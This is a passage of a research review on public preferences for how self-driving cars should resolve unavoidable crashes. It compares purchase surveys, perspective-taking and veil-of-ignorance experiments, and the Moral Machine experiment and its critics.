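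For the UK sample, switching from the harm-minimising rule to the self-protective one was equivalent to a price rise of about £3,170. Suppose a harm-minimising car costs £19,000 and a self-protective car costs £15,000. The £4,000 price difference exceeds the value of the harm-minimising rule by about £830, so the average respondent would choose the self-protective car slightly more often than not. At equal prices, the same respondent would usually choose the harm-minimising car.

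The other estimates match the pattern in the percentages. In the UK, switching from the harm-minimising rule to one that always saves pedestrians was equivalent to a price rise of £10,700. In Japan, where respondents preferred to save pedestrians, the same switch was equivalent to a price cut of £4,180. Switching to the self-protective rule there was equivalent to a price rise of £6,470. The average buyer in both countries would want a discount to accept the self-protective car, but the wider argument assumes that buyers would pay extra for it.

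Despite the averages, a large minority in each country preferred the self-protective car to the harm-minimising one at equal prices, according to the model (65 of 186 respondents in the UK and 105 of 346 in Japan). If real buyers were similarly divided, a manufacturer could find customers for either kind.

The estimates of how much people would pay are less reliable than the findings about which rule they prefer. The most expensive car cost only £8,000 more than the cheapest, so someone who always chose the same rule regardless of price showed only that they valued it at more than £8,000. The UK figure of £10,700, and the £40,000 estimated for some individuals, depend on the model's assumptions about people who never switched rules because of price.

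The experiment also had respondents weigh the crash rule only against price. At the exchange rate that Takaguchi and colleagues used, the average respondent in Morita's survey would pay about £2,950 for a fully self-driving car. Japanese buyers seem unlikely to give up more than twice as much to avoid one crash rule that would matter only in a very rare event. The review by Haghani and colleagues found that hypothetical choices often give sound estimates of how people trade one feature against another. But respondents who are shown only two features are likely to give each more weight than they would when buying a car.

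### Willingness to buy when every car has the same rule

At the start of their survey, Takaguchi and colleagues told respondents that self-driving cars would need programming in advance for collisions. Before describing any particular rule, they asked how likely respondents were to buy such a car in ten years' time. On a scale from 1 to 7, 74% in the UK and 82% in Japan gave an answer above the midpoint. Later they asked the same question about a future in which all self-driving cars had to follow one rule. Willingness to buy fell whichever rule it was:

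| Average likelihood of buying (1 to 7) | UK | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| No rule specified | 5.13 | 5.66 |
| All cars save the most lives | 4.14 | 4.17 |
| All cars save their occupants | 4.13 | 4.12 |
| All cars save pedestrians | 3.58 | 4.77 |

A mandatory self-protective setting put people off buying as much as a mandatory harm-minimising one, which counts against the view that buyers avoid harm-minimising cars because they want protection. In the UK, 47% of respondents said they would still buy if every car saved its occupants. In Japan, the most popular rule was that every car should save pedestrians, and 60% said they would buy under it.

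Takaguchi and colleagues conclude that cars with a personal setting would sell best. But they never asked how likely people were to buy a car whose rule they could choose. They also asked the baseline question before respondents had read the possible rules, so some of the fall from that baseline may come from reading whom each car would sacrifice rather than from having no choice of rule.

Their conclusion has better support when each person's answers are compared across the three rules. About 77% of UK respondents and 79% of Japanese respondents would buy a car under at least one rule, but only 12% and 14% would buy under all three. Most people's willingness to buy therefore depended on the rule, and a choice of rules could satisfy more of them than any single rule. However, respondents were considering worlds in which everyone else's car follows the same rule, which is different from choosing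 a setting for their own car.

Morita reports a cleaner test of regulation, adapted from the last of the 2016 surveys. After all respondents had read about the dilemma, half read that the government required every car to minimise deaths, and half read that manufacturers and consumers were free to decide. The two groups did not differ significantly in their likelihood of buying. In the American survey, where respondents rated both situations, the median was 38 points lower for the regulated car. National differences may explain the different results, as Morita suggests, but people who see both versions are also more likely to notice and respond to the contrast.

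Evidence from the United States remains mixed. Nazari and Noruzoliaee (2025), in *Planning and Policy for Safer Roads with Autonomous Vehicles*, surveyed 176 people in San Francisco and 159 in San Antonio about their willingness to ride in self-driving cars, and fitted a model to simulate how that willingness would change under different crash policies. In San Francisco, willingness fell in every scenario, and respondents were especially sensitive to policies that put pedestrians first. In San Antonio, it was fairly stable and rose modestly, particularly under policies that favoured passengers. Riding in a car is a smaller commitment than buying one, so these results are only indirect evidence about purchases.

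Kim (2025), in *Analysis of autonomous vehicle buyer's decisions*, reports that participants in a Korean virtual reality experiment were more willing to buy a self-driving car when they could make the decision in a trolley dilemma themselves. According to the Asia Business Daily's *Can We Trust AI Decisions in Autonomous Vehicles?*, the 48 participants had five seconds to respond when a sinkhole opened in the road. The result suggests that some buyers value having a say, whichever rule they would pick. But five seconds is a long time to decide in a crash, and a setting chosen in advance may not give the same feeling of control.

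### When the crash rule competes with other features

In *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice?*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked the most realistic purchase question. They ran a choice experiment with 1,032 Koreans in which cars differed in whether they protected the driver or the pedestrian, who was legally responsible for an accident, the yearly probability of an accident, whether the software could be personalised, and price.

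Whether the car protected the driver or the pedestrian had no significant effect on respondents' choices. They found a car substantially more attractive if it had a lower accident probability, or if responsibility fell on the manufacturer or software developer rather than the driver. A manufacturer selling to these customers would gain more by making its cars safer overall, or by accepting liability, than by promising to prioritize passengers.

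Male, urban and lower-income respondents were more likely to prefer cars that protected the driver, so the absence of an average effect may reflect opposing preferences that cancelled out. The experiment also contrasted drivers with pedestrians and did not offer a rule of saving the greater number, so a harm-minimising car might have fared differently. Even so, it is the strongest evidence here against the idea that the crash rule would dominate buyers' decisions, because respondents could weigh the rule against other considerations.

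Respondents' interest in liability also helps to explain what they want from a self-driving car. Shifting responsibility to the manufacturer protects the owner from a lawsuit. This serves the owner's interests as surely as a self-protective crash rule does, and it need not lead to any pedestrian's death. Self-interested buyers may therefore have little reason to insist on a self-protective car if other features serve them better.

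### Why the results differ

The table shows how strongly each sample preferred to buy one car over the other. Where the questions allow, the last column compares the self-protective car with the harm-minimising one, using answers given before any question about particular family members.

| Study | Country | Sample | Purchase question | Size of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morita and Managi | Japan | 14,829 | Likelihood of buying each car, 0 to 100 | Self-protective car ahead by 3 points, averaged over solo and shared rides |
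| Liu and Liu | China | 580 | Intention to use each car and premium they would pay | Self-protective car significantly ahead on both |
| Sui | China | 460 | Would you buy this car, yes or no | Harm-minimising car ahead by 3 percentage points, not significant |
| Takaguchi and colleagues | UK | 186 | Which rule would you choose in your own car | Harm-minimising car ahead by 22 percentage points |
| Takaguchi and colleagues | Japan | 346 | Which rule would you choose in your own car | Harm-minimising car ahead by 9 percentage points; most chose to save pedestrians |
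| Kim and colleagues | South Korea | 1,032 | Choice between cars with five features | No significant effect of protecting driver or pedestrian |

Nationality cannot explain most of the variation between surveys, because the two Japanese surveys produced conflicting results, as did the two Chinese ones. Differences in the samples' makeup also seem to matter little. In the larger Japanese survey, men leaned towards the self-protective car by only about 4 points more than women, so the high share of women in the UK sample could explain only a small part of that sample's preference for saving the most lives.

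Wording probably matters more. Morita and Managi's respondents read a story in which the car would plunge into a river and kill them, while Takaguchi and colleagues' respondents chose among general rules with short descriptions. Endorsing a rule that saves pedestrians is easier than buying a car after picturing one's own death in it. Phrasing also affects answers to the moral question. Morita and Managi's respondents gave an average rating of 60 when asked which action was most moral, but 43 when asked what was morally appropriate for a self-driving car to do in much the same situation.

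The physical details of the crash may matter too. In most of these scenarios, the car must swerve to sacrifice its passengers. *Should it stay, or swerve?* (Habla, Kataria and colleagues, 2024) reversed this in a representative survey of 1,317 Swedes about how cars should be programmed. A rock falls into the road, and the car kills its passengers if it continues and the pedestrians if it swerves. In the basic version, respondents sacrificed the passengers in 78% of choices. The average respondent would let three passengers die to save one pedestrian, and would save the passengers only if there were about four of them. Respondents were not choosing a car to buy, but the result suggests that the Japanese preference for saving pedestrians is not unique to Japan, and that people may object to steering a car into bystanders as well as to a high death toll.

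Imagining a relative in the car is the most consistent influence on people's answers. It moved them towards self-protection in both of Takaguchi and colleagues' samples and in the larger Japanese survey, as it had in 2016. A purchase survey that mentions a child passenger will therefore find more demand for self-protective cars than one that mentions no passenger, and both results will be accurate for the people they describe.

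The number of options also changes the result. When the only choices are two extreme cars, anyone who dislikes being sacrificed can choose only the self-protective one. When a car that always saves pedestrians was added, more than half of the Japanese respondents preferred it, and when the hybrid was added, most of the Chinese respondents chose it over both extremes. The hybrid's success is a reason not to read these surveys too literally, since a manufacturer could sell a car that always puts its owner first by advertising what it does when the owner is safe.

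## Experiments that changed the respondent's point of view or risk

In *Commentary: The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2017) objected that the 2016 scenarios showed respondents only the passenger's point of view. A self-protective car benefits its passenger, but people who buy cars are also pedestrians, and they are in more danger on foot if other cars follow the same crash rule. Respondents who pictured only the ride may not have considered this. Their reluctance to buy a harm-minimising car might then come partly from an incomplete description, and a fuller description might remove that reluctance.

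### Showing both sides of the crash

Martin, Kusev and van Schaik, who had helped write the commentary, later tested the idea in three experiments, reported in *Autonomous Vehicles: How Perspective-Taking Accessibility Alters Moral Judgments and Consumer Purchasing Behavior* (2021). For each experiment, they recruited 300 people online and paid them £1 each. Participants were about 50 years old on average, some twenty years older than those in the 2016 samples.

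In experiment 1a, all participants read about a self-driving car with one passenger that was about to hit ten pedestrians. Half read the story from the passenger's side, as in the 2016 paper. The other half read that they could be either the passenger or one of the ten pedestrians. Each version came in two forms, one about the participant and one about a stranger called Sam. This two-by-two design let the researchers separate the effect of seeing both sides from the effect of being personally involved.

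Participants rated how morally appropriate it was to program a car to swerve, killing its passenger, and how appropriate it was to program it to stay on course. The researchers subtracted the second rating from the first, so a positive score favours swerving, the harm-minimising choice. The average score was 1.2 among people who saw only the passenger's side and 5.0 among those who saw both sides.

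Participants also had to divide all of an imaginary £50,000 between the two cars. Experiment 1b repeated the procedure with an unnamed stranger, in case the name Sam had affected the answers. The table shows how much more people spent on the harm-minimising car than on the self-protective one.

| Experiment and person in the story | Passenger's side only | Both sides |
|---|---|---|
| 1a, the participant | −£10,040 | +£30,027 |
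| 1a, Sam | +£10,640 | +£32,813 |
| 1b, the participant | −£5,973 | +£28,360 |
| 1b, an unnamed stranger | +£11,307 | +£30,813 |

In experiment 1a, people who imagined only being the passenger invested about £20,000 in the harm-minimising car and £30,000 in its rival. Those who were shown both sides invested about £40,000 and £10,000 respectively, which matched their moral judgments. Martin and colleagues concluded that showing both sides had eliminated the inconsistency found in 2016.

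Experiment 1b gave weaker evidence for the inconsistency itself. Answers had a standard deviation of about £31,700, and each group had about 75 people if the four groups were equal in size. A group with no preference between the cars could plausibly have averaged −£5,973 by chance, but the £34,000 difference between the two versions of the story is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

Experiment 2 asked how willing people were to buy and to ride in each car, because dividing a fixed budget does not show whether someone wants either one. When shown only the passenger's side, they preferred the self-protective car by 1.1 points for buying and 1.3 for riding. When shown both sides, they preferred the harm-minimising car by 2.9 points on each question.

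In experiment 2, the number of pedestrians rose to 20, and half the participants imagined a family member in danger with them. Imagining a relative made no significant difference to buying or riding, although it had changed purchase answers in the American, British and Japanese surveys. It did change moral ratings: among people who saw only the passenger's side, those with a relative aboard rated staying on course 1.2 points more appropriate. Their moral and purchase answers already agreed, both favouring self-protection.

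### Why a buyer's position is different

The both-sides story supplies a missing fact, but it also changes the question, because buyers choose the crash rule of the car they ride in, and that car will rarely be the one that hits them when they are on foot.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a person has a yearly chance of 1 in a million of riding in a car that faces the standard choice, and 10 in a million of being among the pedestrians in front of someone else's. The person's yearly risk of death, in chances per million, would be:

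| | Other cars minimise harm | Other cars are self-protective |
|---|---|---|
| Own car minimises harm | 1 | 11 |
| Own car is self-protective | 0 | 10 |

Owning the self-protective car reduces the owner's risk by 1, whatever other people drive. But everyone faces a risk of 10 if all own one, and a risk of 1 if nobody does. A buyer who understands both positions perfectly therefore still faces the social dilemma.

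In the story Martin and colleagues used, there is only one car, and the participant may be inside it or in front of it. The rule they choose therefore determines their risk in both positions, as it would in a vote on a mandatory setting. The extra £30,000 that people spent on the harm-minimising car is thus better evidence that they would accept such a rule for all cars than that they would choose it when buying their own. It is still only indirect evidence about regulation, and most of the 2016 respondents who were asked directly about a law opposed one.

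Participants were told only that they "could be" the passenger or a pedestrian, with no odds given, but Martin and colleagues describe them as having even odds of being either. At even odds, a participant would have a one-in-two chance of dying under either rule, so a preference for saving the ten would have to come from concern for others rather than self-interest. But someone who imagined an equal chance of being any of the eleven people would have ten chances in eleven of being a pedestrian, and might favour the harm-minimising car purely out of self-interest.

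The researchers' own analysis is consistent with both motives. They estimated how much of the effect on purchases moral ratings explained. Among people who read about themselves, the share was about half in experiment 1a and about a third in experiment 1b. The rest, a substantial part of the effect, may reflect self-interest or something else. These estimates are rough because participants gave their moral and purchase answers in random order in one sitting, and the analysis cannot show which answer influenced the other.

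The three experiments had very similar results, but one team ran them all and used almost the same text each time. In her doctoral thesis, Rose Martin extends the objection to many other moral dilemmas that give people only some of the relevant information.

### Reasoning behind a veil of ignorance

The idea of choosing without knowing which affected person one will be predates these experiments. The philosopher John Rawls proposed this "veil of ignorance" in 1971 as a way to identify fair principles for a society. In the economist John Harsanyi's version, the person choosing has an equal chance of being anyone.

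*Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) tested whether reasoning behind a veil of ignorance changes people's moral judgments. Greene, a psychologist, wrote the commentary that *Science* published alongside the 2016 surveys. Across seven experiments with 6,261 people, participants who first reasoned behind the veil made more choices that benefited the greater number. The cases included a medical dilemma, a real donation to charity and a policy for self-driving cars.

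*Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias* (Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, 2021) describes one of these experiments, which had 735 participants and two stages. In the first stage, participants imagined having a 1 in 10 chance of being a car's only passenger and a 9 in 10 chance of being one of nine pedestrians in its path. They said what they would want the car to do, thinking only of themselves. In the second stage, they were given no odds and judged whether it was morally acceptable to program a car to sacrifice its passenger and save the nine.

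The comparison group did the same exercise with the odds reversed, so each participant had a 9 in 10 chance of being the passenger. Both groups therefore did similar arithmetic and thought about both positions, but only the veil group had an equal chance of being any of the people in the scenario. The veil group then judged the harm-minimising car more favourably.

This result complicates Martin and colleagues' 2017 explanation. If access to both perspectives were enough, the comparison group's judgments should have shifted as much as the veil group's, so the odds attached to each position evidently matter too. The comparison group's odds may also have contributed to the difference, because they made the self-protective rule the safer choice and may have shifted later judgments toward it. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since Huang and colleagues report that veil reasoning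 also shifted judgments when the comparison group did no exercise.

Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making*, criticise the first stage, in which participants are told to be selfish and then choose between a 9 in 10 and a 1 in 10 chance of living. They argue that anyone who wants to survive will pick the harm-minimising rule, so the choice is not evidence of concern for others.

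Huang and colleagues give participants an equal chance of being each of the ten people, while Martin and her co-authors want them to have an equal chance of being the passenger or a pedestrian. Equal odds for the two roles remove self-interest from the choice, which helps if the aim is to detect altruism. But they also give one passenger as much weight as all the pedestrians together, which is a strange way to be impartial between people. Martin's criticism is weaker against the second stage, where participants no longer had any odds to exploit and still judged differently.

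The effect can be large for people who would otherwise favour their own side. In 2021, Huang and colleagues asked whether a doctor could give the last ventilator to a 25-year-old instead of a 65-year-old who had arrived just before. Older participants tended to oppose this, but veil-of-ignorance reasoning reversed their opposition.

In the veil-of-ignorance experiments, people judged what a doctor, a lawmaker or a programmer should do for everyone. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* also treats the veil as a way to choose principles that govern AI. Someone can endorse a principle for a whole society and still look for a product that exempts its owner, so the experiments show that people's moral approval can change, but not whether their purchases would change too.

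### Learning one's role after choosing

Bruno, Spoto and colleagues (2023), in *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, examined what people choose once they know which position they would occupy. In their first study, 239 Italians considered a car with one passenger and three pedestrians, two in its path and one just behind them. The participants chose among three rules, which the researchers presented as chances of survival.

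| Rule | Passenger | Each pedestrian in the path | Third pedestrian | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the passenger | 99% | 1% | 99% | 2.00 |
| Save the greater number | 1% | 99% | 99% | 2.98 |
| Spread the risk | 42% | 38% | 90% | 2.08 |

The last column adds up the four people's chances of living. The risk-spreading rule follows maximin, a principle Rawls favoured, which is to make the worst-off person as well off as possible. The lowest chance under this rule is 38%, compared with 1% under the other two. Bruno and colleagues describe its expected value as just below that of saving the greater number, but the sums show a much larger loss, of nearly one expected life in four.

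Participants first saw the percentages without being told which applied to the passenger. Then they saw the roles, but not which role was theirs. Finally, they learned whether they were the passenger or a pedestrian in the car's path.

With the roles hidden, 64% chose to save the greater number, 33% to spread the risk and 4% to protect the passenger. Labelling the roles changed these figures to 52%, 42% and 6%. Among people who then learned that they were the passenger, 28% chose to protect the passenger and 28% to save the greater number, compared with 5% and 72% of those who learned that they were a pedestrian.

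Respondents clearly became more self-interested once they learned their role. Yet the most popular choice among passengers, at 44%, was to spread the risk, and 72% of passengers chose a rule that gave them less than a 50% chance of surviving when a 99% chance was available. Their answers put them in no danger, and they may have wanted to be consistent with the two impartial choices they had just made. Still, a survey with only two options would have forced the 44% to choose an extreme.

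In the second study, 76 people saw the scenes in random order, and whenever they were told their role, they were pedestrians. About a quarter chose the rule that saved the greater number when it would kill them, compared with 64% when it would save them. People therefore protected themselves as pedestrians as well as passengers, which suggests that their choices came from a wish to survive and had little to do with owning the car.

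In the first study, saving the greater number was the most common choice both when the roles were hidden and when they were labelled. With random order, the most common choice was spreading the risk, at 51% when the roles were hidden and 57% when they were labelled. This also weakens the evidence that people behind the veil favour any one answer.

At the end, both groups rated cars that followed each rule. In the first study, the harm-minimising car scored 77 out of 100 for moral acceptability and the passenger-protecting car 38. For willingness to buy, the scores were 58 and 52. In the second study, they were 72 and 35 for morality and 51 and 44 for buying. The harm-minimising car's lead shrank from almost 40 points on morality to 6 or 7 when people considered a purchase, but it still scored higher than the passenger-protecting car.

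These ratings show a gap between approval and willingness to buy, but not the reversal found in 2016. They cannot show that the veil exercise prevented the reversal, because every participant had considered several points of view before rating the cars, and there was no comparison group that had considered only the passenger's.

### In the passenger's seat, on foot and looking on

In a simpler design, each person takes one role and researchers compare the groups. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers* (Mayer, Bell and Buchner, 2021) describes earlier work in which Frank and colleagues had people judge abstract crash scenarios as passengers, pedestrians or observers. Passengers were more willing than pedestrians to sacrifice the pedestrian, but most people in the passenger's position still favoured sacrificing the passenger. When the numbers on each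 side varied, people preferred to lose one life to save many.

Mayer and colleagues studied this question in four experiments with 1,380 people. They reasoned that people are in no immediate danger when they choose cars and crash rules, so an abstract description may suit these decisions better than a vivid one. Bruno and colleagues reported that people favoured saving the greater number overall, but leaned towards protecting themselves when the choice was between one life and no more than five. The tunnel case, with one life on each side, should therefore lead to more self-protective choices than the case with ten pedestrians.

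Virtual reality makes the danger more vivid, but participants are not actually at risk. Kallioinen and colleagues placed people in a virtual car, on the road in front of it, or to one side as observers. According to Bruno and colleagues' summary of the results, taking a particular position made people more favourable to outcomes that protected them.

Other virtual-reality experiments had people steer. Faulhaber and colleagues (2018) found that drivers who had to choose between obstacles generally spared as many virtual people as they could. In a related study, Bergmann and colleagues (2018) reported that drivers were surprisingly willing to sacrifice themselves for others. Virtual reality makes a crash feel more immediate than a written scenario does, so these results count against the idea that concern for others vanishes as soon as danger feels immediate. However, participants knew they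 would not be hurt. A driver's split-second choice is also a poor model of a purchase, which people make slowly and with their families in mind.

In five studies published in 2020, the marketing researcher Tripat Gill found that people considered harm to a pedestrian more acceptable when a self-driving car made the decision than when they imagined driving an ordinary car themselves. They tended to hold the self-driving car responsible. The effect was weaker when the victim was a child or there were five victims.

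Gill's finding suggests that some people would accept a machine causing harm that they would not cause themselves. Similar moral distance arises when people delegate other tasks to AI. In study 5 of the 2016 paper, by contrast, respondents judged the passenger's sacrifice about equally moral whether a human or a computer decided on it. Both results can hold, because Gill asked about harming a pedestrian and the 2016 survey asked about sacrificing the person in the car.

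In 2021, Gill reported that potential buyers regarded crash dilemmas as the most important issue to resolve for self-driving cars, ahead of other technical, legal and ethical problems. This is hard to reconcile with the Korean choice experiment, in which protecting the driver or the pedestrian had no significant effect on choices. People may have thought of the most frightening case because they were asked directly about importance.

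### Risk short of certain death

In nearly all these experiments, someone is sure or almost sure to die. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021) instead varied the risk of injury in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*. In their first experiment, the driver and five pedestrians faced the same risk, and the level of risk affected people's choices. In the second, the risks could differ, and people were more willing to put the driver at risk when the danger to the driver was low or when the danger to the pedestrians was high.

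The third experiment looked for the switching point. For each level of risk to the driver, participants stated how high the pedestrians' risk would have to be before they would make the harm-minimising choice. The answers followed a straight line:

pedestrians' risk at the switching point = a + b × driver's risk

Here *a* is the starting level and *b* is the slope, which was estimated at below one. De Melo and colleagues take this to mean that people will endanger the driver even when the pedestrians' risk is somewhat lower than the driver's.

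This is less generous than it sounds if five pedestrians are in danger. Someone who only wanted to minimise the expected number of injuries would switch once five times the pedestrians' risk exceeded the driver's. With a 60% risk to the driver, they would switch at a 12% risk to the pedestrians, which gives a slope of one fifth. If *a* is zero, a slope of one would mean valuing the driver as much as all five pedestrians together. A slope below one would mean valuing the driver less than that, but it could still mean valuing the driver three or four times as much as each pedestrian. Such a weighting is close to that of the moderate self-protective car Shariff and colleagues described in 2017.

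Ordinary driving involves smaller risks. Uhl (2022) points out that self-driving cars distribute risk among road users all the time, even when no crash is imminent. In a representative survey in Germany, participants used an interactive graphic to choose manoeuvres for such a car in various traffic situations. Besides avoiding collisions, they were willing to accept some risk themselves to benefit other road users. Uhl suggests that the social dilemma may be milder when people face risks instead of certain deaths.

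That seems right for everyday manoeuvres, and it matters for sales because a buyer will experience thousands of them and probably never face a choice between hitting ten pedestrians and hitting a wall. A car that gives cyclists more room at slight risk to its passengers might put off few customers. But small risks to cyclists are also easier to ignore, so buyers might not object to a car that took a little less care around them.

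### How stable the preference is

A person's position shifts their answers in a quite consistent direction. In experiments by Frank and colleagues and by Bruno and colleagues, people assigned to the passenger's seat were more protective of the passenger than people assigned to a position on the road. Sacrificing one person to save many also kept considerable support among people in every position.

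People's preference for the self-protective car is much less stable. In experiment 1a, people who imagined being the passenger favoured it by about £10,000, but mentioning that they might be a pedestrian moved the average by £40,000 in the opposite direction. A preference that can reverse when a few sentences change only weakly supports the first step of the wider argument, that people would want the self-protective machine for themselves when actually choosing one.

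Car buyers probably see the choice more from the passenger's perspective. Dealers talk to them about riding in the car, and the owner of a self-protective car has no selfish reason to dwell on the harm it might do to a stranger. Martin and colleagues recommend that manufacturers present both the passenger's and the pedestrian's perspectives when they advertise safety features. A manufacturer of harm-minimising cars might do so, but a rival could truthfully advertise that its own cars protect the buyer better. Voters and regulators have more reason to consider both perspectives, because the rule they choose would apply to the cars they meet on foot as well as the ones they ride in.

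## The Moral Machine and its critics

In June 2016, the researchers who ran the purchase surveys and several of their colleagues launched the Moral Machine, a website where anyone could say how a self-driving car should behave in an unavoidable crash. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports that about 2.3 million visitors from 233 countries and territories had made 39.61 million decisions by December 2017. Visitors judged how cars in general should behave, much as a voter would, and never chose a car for themselves.

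### Thirteen dilemmas a session

Each dilemma showed a self-driving car whose brakes had suddenly failed. One picture showed who would die if the car stayed on course, and another showed who would die if it swerved. The visitor answered the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on one of the two outcomes. Each side had one to five characters from a cast of 20, including a baby in a stroller, an executive, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. In some dilemmas, a concrete barrier blocked one path, so the passengers would die if the car took it. In others, both groups were pedestrians.

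The dilemmas varied nine factors. Six described the characters: whether they were humans or pets, how many there were, and their age, gender, fitness and social status. A session of 13 dilemmas contained two on each of these factors and one that was entirely random. In every dilemma, the software randomly set the other three factors: whether a group would survive if the car stayed on course or if it swerved, whether the group was in the car or on the crossing, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

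At the end of a session, visitors saw how their choices compared with other people's, which might have influenced any further sessions they played. Awad and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only each person's first complete session. The direction and order of the nine effects stayed the same.

### How to estimate an average effect

Because so many factors change at once, a single answer does not show why someone chose it. Someone who saves two girls on a crossing and lets two old men in the car die may have been thinking of age, sex or who was in the car. To separate the factors, Awad and colleagues calculated an average effect for each one, which is how much more often visitors spared a group with one version of the factor than a group with the other, averaged over everything else in the scene.

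Take passengers and pedestrians, with invented counts. Suppose visitors judge 1,000 dilemmas in which one group is in the car and the other is on a crossing. They spare the pedestrians in 550 and the passengers in 450. The average effect in favour of pedestrians is then:

0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10

This subtraction works because the software assigned the features at random. Over many dilemmas, children and larger groups appear in the car as often as on the crossing, so these differences cancel out. Only pedestrians can cross on red, so the researchers left out dilemmas with signals when comparing pedestrians with passengers. Otherwise, disapproval of jaywalkers would have looked like a preference for passengers.

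An average effect does not show how opinion is divided. An effect of 0.10 could mean that everyone leans slightly towards pedestrians, or that one visitor in ten always spares them and the other nine ignore who is in the car.

### Main results and the three country clusters

Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. The effect for age was 0.49, meaning that visitors saved the younger group over the older one about three times in four. In descending order of strength, visitors' remaining preferences were for people crossing legally, people of higher status, the fit, women, pedestrians, and whichever group would survive if the car stayed on course. Nearly half a million visitors also reported their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion, and none of these characteristics reversed any of the nine preferences.

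Awad and colleagues then grouped 130 countries by how similar their nine effects were. The Western cluster included North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consisted of Latin America, France and some territories with French ties. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one, where visitors also strongly preferred to save women and fit people.

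The preference for saving more lives was strong worldwide, but people in individualistic cultures gave more weight to the number of lives than people in collectivistic cultures did. A harm-minimising rule for cars might therefore be easier to defend in some countries than in others.

### Passengers against pedestrians

Of the nine factors, the one closest to the choice between the two kinds of car is whether a group was inside the vehicle. Visitors favoured pedestrians, but only slightly. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) gives the effect as about 0.1, which means visitors spared the pedestrians roughly 55% of the time. Only the effect for staying on course, at 0.06, was smaller.

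All three clusters shared this weak preference to about the same extent, but most Japanese respondents in Takaguchi and colleagues' survey wanted every car to save pedestrians. A cluster's average can hide how one country differs, and the survey respondents were choosing a general rule instead of judging single crashes.

The result for passengers and pedestrians is also the least robust of the nine. Visitors were younger and more often male than the general population, so Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match census data on age, sex, income and education. This was the only effect that did not keep both its direction and its rank. In the accepted manuscript, they described the preference for pedestrians as apparently too weak to be fully relevant to policy debates, but they left that remark out of the published version.

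Ten of the 13 dilemmas in a session had equal numbers on each side, and no group had more than five members. Most dilemmas were therefore closer to Millar's tunnel than to the case of one passenger and ten pedestrians. In the 2016 surveys, only 23% of respondents approved of sacrificing a passenger to save one pedestrian, whereas on the website pedestrians survived slightly more often than not. One likely reason is that the car in the 2016 stories had to swerve to save the pedestrian, while on the website staying on course saved the pedestrians as often as it killed them.

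The effect of group size is more informative about the harm-minimising car. It was about five times as large as the effect of being in the car, so the average visitor would have decided mainly by the number of lives. A self-protective car that killed five pedestrians to save one passenger would violate both the preference for saving more lives and the preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers.

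### Approval without a purchase

The Moral Machine results do not show which car people would buy. Visitors to the site saw each crash from outside and were not cast as the passenger, a pedestrian or the car's owner. Awad and colleagues also did not vary whether the characters were the visitor's relatives, a detail that changed the answers in several purchase surveys. They expect people's willingness to buy self-driving cars to depend on how acceptable the ethical rules are, but they did not measure that willingness.

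The millions of decisions in the Moral Machine data therefore concern only what people approve of, not what they would buy, and are not further evidence that buyers want self-protective cars. They do show that approval of saving more lives extends well beyond the American online workers who answered the 2016 surveys.

Even that approval may not last. The researchers noted in their manuscript that preferences might change once cars had killed identifiable people, because the website's visitors considered only abstract victims.

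### An option to treat people equally

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) objected that the Moral Machine website forced people to discriminate. A visitor who thought a car should ignore sex could not say so, and had to let either the man or the woman die. They asked what would happen if the website made people choose between black and white victims. The totals might reveal a racial bias, but few people would conclude that the public wanted racist cars.

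Their first study had 2,352 participants from the United States and the United Kingdom. Half had to choose between groups, as on the Moral Machine website, and their answers closely matched the website's results. The other half could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally. Between men and women, 87.7% of participants saved the women when they had to choose, but 97.9% treated the two equally when they had that option.

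In a second study with 843 Americans, the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose this option when the people differed in sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) or status (84.7%), but 53.1% preferred to spare people obeying the law over people breaking it. In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. Nine in ten preferred the car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people at risk, over one that also considered age, sex and status.

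In their published reply, Awad and colleagues argued that the wording had made equality look attractive. The first two options described killing one group to save the other, but the third did not use the word "kill". They suggested that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would have described the third option just as accurately. In Bigman and Gray's second study, where the third option did mention killing, support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower on half of the questions.

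The team also pointed out that visitors who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it themselves. If millions had done so, the effect of age would have disappeared. In Bigman and Gray's first study, about 80% of participants wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally. If 80% of the website's visitors had ignored age, the other 20% could have produced an effect of at most 0.20, less than half of the 0.49 observed. However, visitors who wanted cars to ignore age still had to choose between the groups, and may have used age to break the tie when the groups were the same size and differed in little else.

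The reply's best evidence came from a part of the website that the team had not previously published. After a session, visitors could set a slider for each factor to show how much it should matter, with the midpoint standing for equal treatment. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the most common setting was equality for sex, fitness, passengers against pedestrians, and staying on course, but not for species, number of lives, age or obeying the law. The sliders clearly conflicted with the dilemmas only on social status, where visitors had favoured high-status people in the dilemmas but set the slider to equality.

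The sliders began at positions based on each visitor's earlier choices, which may have discouraged large changes. But the pattern was similar when the team counted only the sliders that people had moved.

The two teams disagree about age but agree on what matters most for choosing between cars. In Bigman and Gray's survey, equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except the one about saving more or fewer lives. This included the question about passengers and pedestrians, where the sliders gave the same result. These answers describe the harm-minimising car, so the case for it as the public's moral ideal becomes stronger when people can ask for equal treatment, although neither team asked whether anyone would buy it.

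### The sample and the use of votes

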